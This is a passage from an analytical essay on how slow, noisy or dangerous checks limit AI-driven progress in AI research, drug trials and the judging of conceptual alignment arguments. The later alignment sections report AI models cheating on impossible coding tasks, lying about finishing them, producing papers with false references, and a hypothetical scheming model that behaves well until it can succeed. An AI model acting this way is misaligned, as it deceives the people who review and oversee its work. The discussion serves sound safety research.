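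Even on tasks that can be graded, a training idea still has to carry over to a large model, and the agents' weak-to-strong method failed to carry over to Claude Sonnet 4. If METR's central estimate is right, enough of Anthropic's ideas carried over to double its rate of progress. That would be evidence against the cost of full runs rigidly limiting progress, at least over one year and with however much the company expanded its computing for experiments. Both companies' reports fit a milder limit, in which each further gain in staff productivity adds less to overall progress, but they also fit several other explanations.

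Separate figures for each stage would test this better. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, needs the largest runs, while developers can test many ideas for later training in hours. If expensive checks are the limit, AI should have sped up the later stages much more than pre-training. METR published no such breakdown, but Anthropic presumably has the data to produce one.

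## Laboratory experiments and clinical trials: when the answer takes months or years

Experimental biology and medicine are the clearest cases of latency limiting what AI can add, because the wait depends on living cells, patients and how fast a disease progresses. A company can often shorten a training run by using more chips, but finding out how a drug affects a patient's lungs over a year takes at least a year.

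### A growing backlog of hypotheses

In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech tried to measure how AI is changing scientific work. They drew on 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized models, and a survey of 637 researchers in the US and UK. The evidence on bottlenecks comes mainly from the survey, because the conversations show what people ask an AI to do but not what happens in the laboratory afterwards.

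In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) reports that the researchers said AI saved them about seven hours a week. But 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output, which is more than an hour and three quarters for someone who saved seven hours.

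These are the researchers' own estimates, and METR has warned that programmers' estimates of this kind can be quite unreliable. The team recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Google also sells AI tools to scientists, and a growing backlog may suit the company because it implies that the AI's ideas are worth testing and that laboratories are holding them up.

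The study did not measure how good the untested hypotheses are. Codreanu told Gamble that many seem worth considering. But if most were poor, the backlog could double without delaying any discoveries. The survey is reasonable evidence of where researchers feel held up, but weak evidence of how much faster science would move with more laboratories.

### Rentosertib's path from 2019 to 2030

The development of a single drug gives firmer evidence because its dates are known. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026), a biotechnology company that designs drugs with AI, announced the first patient in a Phase III trial of rentosertib. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. The company hopes for approval by September 2030, four years later.

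Insilico's software ranked possible targets, proteins that a drug might act on, and put TNIK at the top. A second program then generated molecules to block it. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that going from target to preclinical candidate, a molecule ready for formal safety studies, took about 18 months.

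A drug then normally goes through three phases of trials. Phase I tests its safety in a small group, Phase II is an initial test of whether it helps patients, and Phase III tests that in a larger group. The table combines the 18 months, the Phase II dates from *AI Meets IPF* (an account by the drug's developers), and the schedule Proffitt (2026) reports in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*. The mid-2021 date is an estimate, and everything after September 2026 is planned.

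| Stage | Dates | Months | What mainly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | End of 2019 to mid-2021 | 18 | Design and laboratory tests |
| Safety studies, including Phase I | Mid-2021 to June 2023 | 24 | Animal tests, permissions, healthy volunteers |
| Phase IIa | June 2023 to August 2024 | 14 | Nine months' recruitment, 12 weeks' treatment |
| Gap before Phase III | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 | Analysis, planning, permissions, money |
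| Phase III recruitment | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 | Finding 320 patients |
| Last patient's treatment, first results | November 2028 to December 2029 | 13 | 52 weeks of treatment |
| Application and approval | December 2029 to September 2030 | 9 | Paperwork and the regulator |

AI mainly shortened the first stage. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that after the candidate stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic." In a July release, Insilico Medicine (2026) puts the usual time for early drug discovery at two and a half to four years, so AI saved 12 to 30 months. Without that saving, the whole path would take 141 to 159 months instead of 129, so the overall speed-up is between 9% and 23%. An AI that did the first stage overnight would cut only another 14% from the total.

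Even the 9% to 23% is uncertain. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* cautions that the 18-month figure comes from the industry itself, and nobody knows how long this drug would have taken without AI.

The 52 weeks of treatment can't be shortened as long as the trial has to measure a year's effect, but other later stages are less fixed. The time needed for recruitment depends partly on money. Insilico expects to need about 50 hospitals, so each would enrol one patient roughly every four months. A hundred hospitals, each recruiting at the same rate, would finish 13 months sooner, which is about as much time as AI saved in discovery by the lower estimate, but it may be hard to find another 50 hospitals with suitable patients. The 25-month gap before Phase III was longer than the whole search for the drug, and AI could plausibly help with some of the planning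 and paperwork in such gaps.

Insilico also saved time by skipping Phase IIb in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. That phase would normally have tested the drug in more patients before Phase III. The decision to run a four-year programme therefore relies heavily on 12 weeks of treatment in 71 people.

### A noisy result in 71 patients

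The Phase IIa trial divided those 71 patients among three dosing plans and a placebo. It mainly tested safety, but it also measured *forced vital capacity*, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest once-daily dose had gained an average of 98.4 millilitres (95% interval 10.9 to 185.9), while the 17 on placebo had lost an average of 20.3 millilitres (95% interval from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6).

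The difference between the groups is about 119 millilitres. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a 95% interval of −10 to 250 millilitres, so chance could still explain it. The highest once-daily dose was also the best of three dosing plans, so its result is likely to be a slight overestimate (the winner's curse). The 98.4 millilitres is the change from the patients' own starting level, though some reviews wrongly describe it as an improvement over placebo.

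In small groups, a single reading can also change the average substantially. According to BioSpace's *Insilico Aces Second Mid-Stage IPF Trial in a Row*, Insilico first announced a loss of 62.3 millilitres in the placebo group. That is three times the published figure. In a group of 17, one reading that is off by 600 millilitres moves the average by 35 millilitres. Two patients in the trial, one of them on placebo, had readings that differed by more than 600 millilitres between screening and the start of treatment.

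If half the 320 patients in Phase III take a placebo, and patients vary as much as they did in Phase IIa, the uncertainty in the difference between the two groups will shrink from about 130 millilitres either way to about 43. A machine-learning team can usually reduce noise by paying for more runs in parallel, but a drug company has to find more patients, which adds to the wait as well as the cost.

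### Early biomarkers and a surrogate that misled

The most direct way to shorten a trial is to measure something that changes sooner. Doctors call this a *surrogate measure*, a proxy for what patients care about, such as living longer. Lung capacity is already a surrogate, and a blood test might give a result even sooner. In the Phase IIa trial, levels of COL1A1, a protein involved in making scar tissue, tended to fall most in patients whose lung capacity improved. If that relationship held in larger trials, a company could compare doses within weeks.

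Few early measures have been shown to be that reliable. McCrear (2026), in *Inhaled LTI-03 for IPF*, describes 12-week results from a trial of another drug for the same disease. Eight of 24 patients had gained lung capacity and 11 had lost at most 5.7%. But the company didn't yet know which patients were on placebo, and the 5.7% threshold is not a validated sign of early response.

A third drug, bexotegrast, did well on two early measures. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that 12 weeks of treatment in Phase II reduced the collagen signal in lung scans by 20% and slowed the loss of lung capacity. The drug's developer, Pliant Therapeutics, stopped a larger trial in 2025 over safety concerns. The early measures may have accurately reflected the drug's effect on scarring, but they didn't cover its harms.

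The best-known failure of a surrogate comes from heart medicine. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, only in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Counting heartbeats more accurately would not have revealed the danger, because every participant had already passed the surrogate test.

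A surrogate is safer to rely on when trials of earlier drugs of the same kind have shown that it predicts the real outcome. Rentosertib acts on a target that no approved drug for this disease acts on, so experience with the older drugs is a weaker guide. If AI is good at finding unfamiliar targets, researchers will have less reason to trust existing surrogates when they test drugs that act on those targets.

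### Automated laboratories and simulation

Robots can run experiments day and night, which increases the number of checks per week more than it shortens each check. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) points out that cells still need time to grow and chemical reactions time to finish. It also describes automated laboratories as expensive, early in development and suitable for only some fields. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that these laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that animal work is much harder to automate.

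A team that relies on robots gives up coverage of whatever the robots can't test. Insilico used an automated laboratory to show that blocking TNIK reduces several markers of ageing in cells. The company adds that this doesn't establish rentosertib, its TNIK inhibitor, as an anti-ageing drug, which only long studies in people could do.

Simulation is faster still, but it covers only what researchers know how to model. Insilico's software designed molecules to fit a particular pocket in TNIK, and the first ones that chemists made bound to it tightly. But laboratory tests showed that liver enzymes would break them down quickly and that they dissolved poorly, so the team had to redesign them before it arrived at rentosertib. Simulation narrows the search, but Insilico says it still typically makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules per project.

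Ren and colleagues also tested their target-finding software by training it on data published before a certain date and checking whether it could predict which targets drug companies took up later. This kind of test gives an immediate answer about events that took years. But it measures how well the software predicts companies' interest, and many targets that interest companies never lead to a working drug.

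### Fewer failed trials

AI could help a great deal without shortening any trial, by choosing drugs that are more likely to pass. This is the best reply to the claim that slow checks leave AI little to contribute. Google DeepMind reports a small laboratory example in which Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and the company's Co-Scientist system chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of the system's drugs helped and neither of Peltz's did. Five drugs are far too few for a general conclusion, and the company presumably chose to publicize a success.

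Clinical trials provide somewhat more evidence. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports the counts below, which come from a study of AI-discovered drugs by Jayatunga and colleagues. The intervals are Wilson intervals calculated from the counts.

| Trial phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | 95% interval | Usual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 (88%) | 69% to 96% | 40% to 65% |
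| Phase II | 4 of 10 (40%) | 17% to 69% | 29% to 40% |

The Phase I advantage is probably not luck. More recent figures from IQVIA (2026), a company that runs and analyses clinical trials, also show a benefit, with a 75% success rate for AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies. But AI may not explain all of it. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the objection that most of these programmes work on familiar biology, where safety problems are less likely. That would fit the Google–MIT survey, in which about half the researchers said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

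Raising the Phase I success rate also saves only Phase I trials, which are usually the smallest and cheapest. About 7.9% of drugs that enter Phase I eventually win approval, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, so one approval takes about 12.7 drugs. Suppose half of these now pass Phase I, which leaves 6.3 to test in Phase II. If AI raises the Phase I success rate to 88% and changes nothing else, a company needs to start with only 7.2 drugs, but it must still test 6.3 in Phase II. If AI instead doubled the Phase II success rate, the number of drugs tested in Phase II per approval would halve to 3.2.

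Phase II success is therefore the figure to watch, but ten results are too few to estimate it reliably. PitchBook, a financial data company, compares the 40% with a current industry average of 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. Other accounts compare it with a historical average of about 40%, which leaves no advantage. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists several clear disappointments, including Recursion's REC-994, which showed limited efficacy. As of October 2026, no drug discovered by AI had full approval in the US, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026).

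It will take years to find out whether AI chooses drugs that work better, because the answer depends on the same slow trials. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true Phase II success rate of 40% from one of 29%, researchers would need the results of about 140 AI-discovered drugs.

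## Conceptual alignment arguments judged by people

Some questions in alignment research can't be settled by measuring outcomes, as even a years-long clinical trial eventually does, at least not before people need the answer. For example, nobody can yet measure whether a training method that works on today's models will stay safe in systems more capable than any yet tested. Researchers can only argue about this, and other researchers have to judge the arguments. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call such questions *conceptual*. Nobody has the right answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments.

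### An argument about a model that doesn't exist yet

Suppose the honesty team's method has worked on every model the team has tried, and the team now wants to use it on a much more capable one. It offers this argument:

1. In training, the method rewarded the model for telling the truth and never for lying.
2. It is simpler for a model to be honest in general than to be honest only when someone can check, so training tends to produce general honesty.
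3. This will remain true of more capable models.
4. The new model will therefore be honest even when nobody can check.

The team can compare the claim about rewards with its training records, and it can run experiments on existing models to see whether training tends to produce general honesty. But it can't test the claim about more capable models, because nobody has built them. A critic might reply that a very capable model will recognize tests easily, so learning to be honest only during tests will no longer be much harder than learning to be honest in general. Both the claim and the reply are plausible, and no benchmark or proof can now settle which is right, so the team asks experts.

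### What an expert verdict costs

Cooper and colleagues asked experts to rate critiques of arguments about AI safety, ethics, decision theory and other subjects. Rating a short critique took about 5 to 15 minutes. To test the ratings, four to six people rated the same 52 critiques and then spent seven to eight hours in meetings about their disagreements. If all the critiques were short and everyone came to the meetings, this took roughly 50 to 120 hours of expert time, or one to two hours per critique. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid safety researchers, rating and discussing one critique costs about $150 to $340, compared with $5 for the honesty team's 200-question test.

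Formal review is also slow. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, received 9,122 papers in 2021. More than 9,000 volunteers helped review them, and authors waited four months for a decision, according to Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* If a paper takes two months to write, an AI that wrote it instantly would speed up the cycle of writing and review by a factor of 1.5 at most.

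### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS organizers have twice measured how much luck affects these decisions by sending about a tenth of the papers to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and look back on it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed about acceptance | 26% | 23% |
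| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About 50% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

If the 2021 correlation is the reliability of one committee's score, reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take about seven independent committees, or at least 21 reviewers per paper. Covering all the papers submitted that year would take more than 190,000 reviews.

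Luck matters more when reviewers are more selective. If the 2021 conference had accepted only the papers its committees wanted to highlight, one committee would have chosen 29 of the duplicated papers and the other 25, with only three in common. If AI multiplies the number of submissions but not the number of places, reviewers will have to be more selective, and more of the outcomes will depend on chance.

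Most of these papers were not conceptual. Cooper and colleagues' ratings are closer to the honesty team's case, and their raters agreed more. One of their examples is an argument that claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The first critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts scored it 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The same experts gave 0.95, 1 and 1 to another critique, which identifies the moral claim hidden in the second premise. Claude Opus 4, a leading model at the time, gave the first critique 0.9.

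On the 52 shared critiques, the experts' first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13, on a measure that combines several scores between 0 and 1. After discussion, they differed by 0.06 to 0.07. One rater's average difference fell from 0.12 to 0.08 when she double-checked her ratings before the discussion, so haste probably caused some of the disagreement. Only three large disagreements remained after the meetings. The experts agreed about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true.

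This supports Cooper and colleagues' central idea that people can judge arguments more reliably than conclusions. But the honesty team needs a conclusion because it has to decide whether to train the new model.

### Errors that reviewers share

More reviewers help only if their errors are independent. Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into a part shared by all of a paper's reviewers, a part due to the reviewer's general strictness, and a part reflecting that reviewer's opinion of the particular paper. After they corrected for strictness, the shared and individual parts were about equal.

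They use this to explain the correlation of 0.55 between committees. But if the individual parts were independent, averaging three reviewers should have raised that correlation to about 0.75. It may have been lower because reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, so that part of what they shared was error. In 2021, the two committees reached opposite unanimous decisions on 24 papers.

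Comparing two committees' decisions can't reveal an error that both make. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if both committees simply chose the papers with the most references, they would agree perfectly and still choose badly.

To look for such errors, researchers need to compare the verdicts with some later outcome, and Cortes and Lawrence used citations. Among 414 accepted papers, review scores had almost no correlation (0.05) with citations seven years later. Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores did go with more citations. Reviewers therefore seem better at recognizing weak papers than at ranking good ones, though citations are a crude measure of quality, and any relationship is harder to detect among accepted papers because their scores are more alike.

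The honesty team has no equivalent of citations, because the outcome that matters is how a future model behaves. So nobody can measure the coverage of expert judgement on this question. Cooper and colleagues' raters might agree because they are right or because they have read the same work, and the paper acknowledges that other raters might have given different results.

### AI reviewers with and without the code

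AI reviewers cost far less than committees, but they can miss a great deal. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ResearchArena, in which three AI agents wrote 117 computer-science papers. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave the best agent's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR, another leading conference.

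Zhang and colleagues also compared this reviewer's verdicts on 200 human-written papers with the conference's decisions. The NeurIPS experiment measured how a second human committee does on the same kind of test.

| Second opinion from | Accepts papers the first committee accepted | Accepts papers the first committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Another human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | 49% | 15% |
| AI reviewer, manuscript only (ICLR 2025) | 76% | 52% |

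ICLR accepts about 32% of all submissions and only about 41% of those the AI reviewer would accept. A second human committee's decisions are noisy too, but its approval is much better evidence. The comparison is rough because the conferences differ and Zhang and colleagues had to infer the AI's decisions from its written reviews.

Zhang and colleagues then had AI reviewers inspect each paper's code and logs as well as its text, and finally audited all the papers themselves.

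| Agent that wrote the papers | Score from text alone | Fall in score with code and logs | Papers that didn't match their own code or results | Papers with false references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 0.85 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 0.42 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 0.86 | 77% | 72% |

The two kinds of AI review also used different reviewers, so access to the code may not explain the whole fall. The audit is stronger evidence because a number in a paper either matches the log or it doesn't. Most of the mismatches aren't visible in the manuscript, so the text-only reviewer's main weakness was coverage.

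The honesty team can also give reviewers its training records and experiments, which would help them judge the claims about past training. Reviewers have to judge the claim about more capable models from the text alone, because no code or logs support it.

### Carlsmith's case for automating testable work first

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed a way round this problem in 2025. The argument has four steps:

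1. People judge research well when experiments or formal methods can contradict it, and much less well when they can only think and argue about it.
2. Much alignment research is testable in this way, so researchers should automate that part first.
3. A huge amount of automated experimental work would produce better methods for checking AI systems, such as tools for reading a model's internal signals and for predicting how its training will generalize.
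4. Researchers could then use these methods to judge conceptual work, and eventually to automate it.

Carlsmith defines conceptual work by how people can evaluate it. Einstein's theory of relativity took a lot of abstract thought but doesn't count, because experiments could test it. Carlsmith's limited first goal is AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Reaching that goal may not require any major advance that people can't test, whereas making a superintelligent system safe probably will.

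The claim about human judgement is broadly right, but the NeurIPS results show that reviewers disagree a lot even about papers full of experiments. This suggests that science does better than philosophy mainly because later experiments correct the reviewers, not because the reviewers are reliable. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travels through an invisible "aether" until experiments and relativity forced them to give it up.

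There is now some evidence that AI can automate the testable part of alignment research. Chen and colleagues' agents found methods that reduced alignment failures, including on unseen tests. But people chose the failures and the benchmarks. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even routine-looking experiments involve judgement, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a conversation.

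Researchers can test the new checking methods on questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that are easy for experts to judge but hard for non-experts. If non-experts with AI help reach the experts' verdicts, the method works on those tasks. They also suggest using finished research projects too recent to be in the AI's training data.

Extending this to conceptual work is the weakest step. Suppose one AI judge has learned to recognize sound arguments and another has learned to recognize arguments that convince experts. Their verdicts will differ only where the experts are wrong, and in conceptual work nobody can identify those cases.

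Evidence is mixed on whether skills learned in mathematics and code carry over to conceptual reasoning. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that letting models reason at length before answering barely improved their ratings of critiques. They suspect that companies train this reasoning mostly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't generalize well to philosophy. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reported that models' scores had risen steadily since late 2024. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 in August 2026, against an estimated ceiling of about 91.

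Most of that index comes from a larger set of rated arguments. Epoch AI explains that a model's score on this part is the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Disagreement among the experts limits the score to about 85. A model that reached that limit would predict the experts' ratings as well as the experts themselves do, and would probably share their mistakes.

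Even so, Carlsmith's plan would reduce the work left for people. Experts would have to judge whether one checking method can be trusted on conceptual arguments, instead of judging a thousand of them individually. But a mistake about the method would affect all thousand verdicts.

### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could badly mislead a company even if no AI tries to sabotage the research. Before deploying a new model, the company has to estimate the probability that the model is *scheming*, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. To do this, researchers must judge how much each experiment reveals about the model, and then combine the results.

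They give several reasons why reviewers may find AI's errors harder to catch than human ones. Training an AI on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they don't. AI also makes mistakes a person wouldn't, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. It can produce more research than anyone can read carefully, and it may eventually rely on arguments no human can follow.

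Combining results can create too much confidence when they rely on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming. If the company starts out thinking that scheming is as likely as not, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the model is safe, then ten independent papers reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 59,000. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, there is still a 10% chance that this theory is wrong, and the papers are worthless if it is, then the chance of scheming is about 5%. It would stay at about 5% even after a thousand more papers based on the same theory.

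This part of the case is arithmetic, and it also applies to human research. There is less evidence that AI makes the problem worse. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and another in which GPT-5.5 lied about finishing such tasks 29% of the time. These results show that AI can produce misleading work, but people did catch it. No experiment in the paper compares how often reviewers miss AI and human errors. The ResearchArena audit also found big differences between agents, so the problem may depend heavily on which AI a company uses.

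The value of human review depends on whether establishing safety requires arguments that people can't follow. If a company can establish safety from several independent lines of ordinary evidence, human experts can check each one. The alignment researcher David Africa (2026) notes in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that high-level conceptual judgement would matter much less in this case. If safety depends on an argument that people can't follow, no amount of extra human review will be enough.

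### Splitting an argument into checkable parts

One remedy is to divide a hard judgement into easier ones. The honesty team could ask an engineer to check the training records, run experiments on whether honesty generalizes, and ask the experts to judge only the claim about more capable models. In *debate*, a well-known version of this idea, two AI systems argue about a claim until they narrow their disagreement to a single point, which a person judges.

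Software can already do some of the routine checking. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes an AI auditor that caught all 23 planted claims that cited nonexistent experiments. With only 23 trials, its true miss rate for such claims could still be as high as about 12%. It caught only 22% of planted experiments that no claim used. The paper doesn't try to automate judgements of significance or novelty.

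*From Prose to Properties* (2026) turns a paper's claims into properties that a program can test by running the original code. In one case, the tests showed that a paper stated a setting its code didn't use. But a claim can pass every test and still be wrong, because someone has to choose which properties to test and may leave out an important one. The reference answers for the evaluation came from automated tools that shared a component with the checker, so an error in that component could have affected both.

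Splitting an argument helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. In the honesty team's argument, the claim about more capable models is as hard to judge alone as it was within the whole argument. Someone also has to combine the judgments of the parts. If an argument needs five steps and experts give each a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right could be from 75% to 95%, depending on how much the possible errors overlap. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods, including debate, have no good way to handle this. Africa adds that Google DeepMind's work on debate has gone slowly, partly because the judges' errors were too closely correlated.

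Another proposal is to have an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can read. A second AI then tries to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and its success measures how much of the research they preserve. This would reduce the reading, but a mistake shared across the original research would carry over into the new studies without lowering the score.

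Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that one team hide errors in papers while another team, with AI help, looks for them. This seems the most useful proposal for measuring reviewers, because it gives a rate of missed errors. The rate covers only the kinds of error that the first team thought to plant, so the true rate may be higher.

### Checks that are too dangerous to run

The one direct test of the honesty team's argument is to build the more capable model, give it real power and see what happens. Charlie Griffin discusses such tests in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. Researchers often have to choose between direct evidence and safe evidence. For example, testing a new drug on patients gives direct evidence but may kill them, and the safer test in a dish may not predict what the drug does in a person.

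Griffin thinks this choice is harder in alignment than in capability research. A company that wants AI to make money can eventually measure its profit, and a failed attempt usually costs it money or causes legal trouble. But nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then adjust the training. Griffin claims only that researchers can usually collect feedback on capabilities safely, not that capability research itself is safe. If this difference persists as AI improves itself, alignment research could fall behind even if alignment is solvable.

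If the possible harm from a check is limited, one could count the danger as part of the check's cost. For example, if a trial has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of damage, its expected cost rises by $100,000, and the company can decide whether the result is worth that much. For a catastrophe from which nobody could recover, one could call the cost unlimited, which at least leads to the right decision.

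But the danger of this test differs from an ordinary cost in two ways. First, a training run costs the same whether or not the method works, while the dangerous test does harm only if the argument is wrong, and the team would then discover its mistake too late to use the information. Second, a bigger budget can pay for a large training run but can't make this test acceptable unless someone finds a way to contain the model.

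Danger is important enough to record separately, but it is better to treat it as a condition that decides which checks a team can use at all than as a fifth dimension. The remaining checks can then be described by their cost, latency, noise and coverage. If the direct test is too dangerous to run, the team is left with checks that have poorer coverage and cannot find out how much coverage it has lost.

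A company could reduce the danger by making each model only slightly more capable than the last. Each argument would then have to cover a smaller step, and a failure might be mild enough to learn from. But if each safety assessment has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake over ten generations of models is almost 10%. A scheming model might also behave well until it was capable enough to succeed, in which case the earlier steps would give no warning.

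### When experts disagree about what is good

Cooper and colleagues found that experts often disagreed because they had read the same text differently. Rewriting the unclear sentence is a better remedy than averaging the scores, which combines answers to two different questions. Experts also disagreed about how much detail a critique needs and whether an argument had already allowed for an objection. A clearer scoring guide can settle some of these cases.

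Other disagreements remain when everyone understands the text. Three were left after the meetings, and in one of them the raters differed over how convincing a thought experiment was. Similarly, when the NeurIPS organizers surveyed authors, co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better, although they presumably knew the papers well.

Disagreements between experts about what matters in an argument don't fit under cost, latency, noise or coverage. They aren't noise, because each expert may give the same answer every time. They aren't a coverage problem either, because judging coverage requires agreement about what matters. If half of all experts would score an argument at 0.9 and half at 0.1, a large enough panel will reliably produce an average near 0.5, a score that no expert would give.

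Two experts might agree that a new model has a 1% chance of deceiving its users in some serious way, but disagree about whether that is low enough to go ahead. One may accept 1%, while the other wants 1 in 10,000. More evidence about the model could satisfy both, but it can't show which standard is right. When experts disagree in this way, the team should report their verdicts separately, along with the standard behind each.

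### Objections, literature and counterexamples

AI can already help with conceptual work when it produces something specific that a person can check. An expert can often judge an objection in minutes once someone has thought of it. A claim that an argument has no serious flaw is much harder to check, because the expert would have to know about every objection the AI missed.

The evidence that AI finds useful objections is encouraging but limited. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that people spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques, though this was a much simpler task than judging alignment research. In Cooper and colleagues' 2025 test, one expert rechecked her ratings with access to the opinions of the best AI judges, and felt that these helped little beyond the rechecking itself. Models have improved a lot since then.

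AI can also sort objections before people read them. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that fine-tuning a model on the expert ratings brought its verdicts closer to the experts', mostly because it got better at recognizing poor critiques. Another AI can write a thousand objections overnight. An expert would need 80 to 250 hours to read them all, but only one to two and a half hours to read the ten that a judge ranks highest. The team should also read a random sample of the rest, because a judge trained on familiar objections may reject an original one.

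When an AI searches the literature, anyone can look up the papers it cites, which matters given how many false references the ResearchArena audit found. It is much harder to tell whether the AI has missed a paper that refutes the argument.

Counterexamples are easiest to check when the claim is precise. If the honesty team stated its claim about simplicity mathematically, an AI could look for a counterexample, and a proof assistant could confirm the result. People would still have to judge whether the mathematical statement captures what the team meant by honesty. Africa suggests asking an AI for 20 possible formal versions of a concern and letting a researcher choose among them. In March 2026, Africa guessed that this kind of help might make such work about twice as productive over the following 18 months, but called the quantitative evidence thin.
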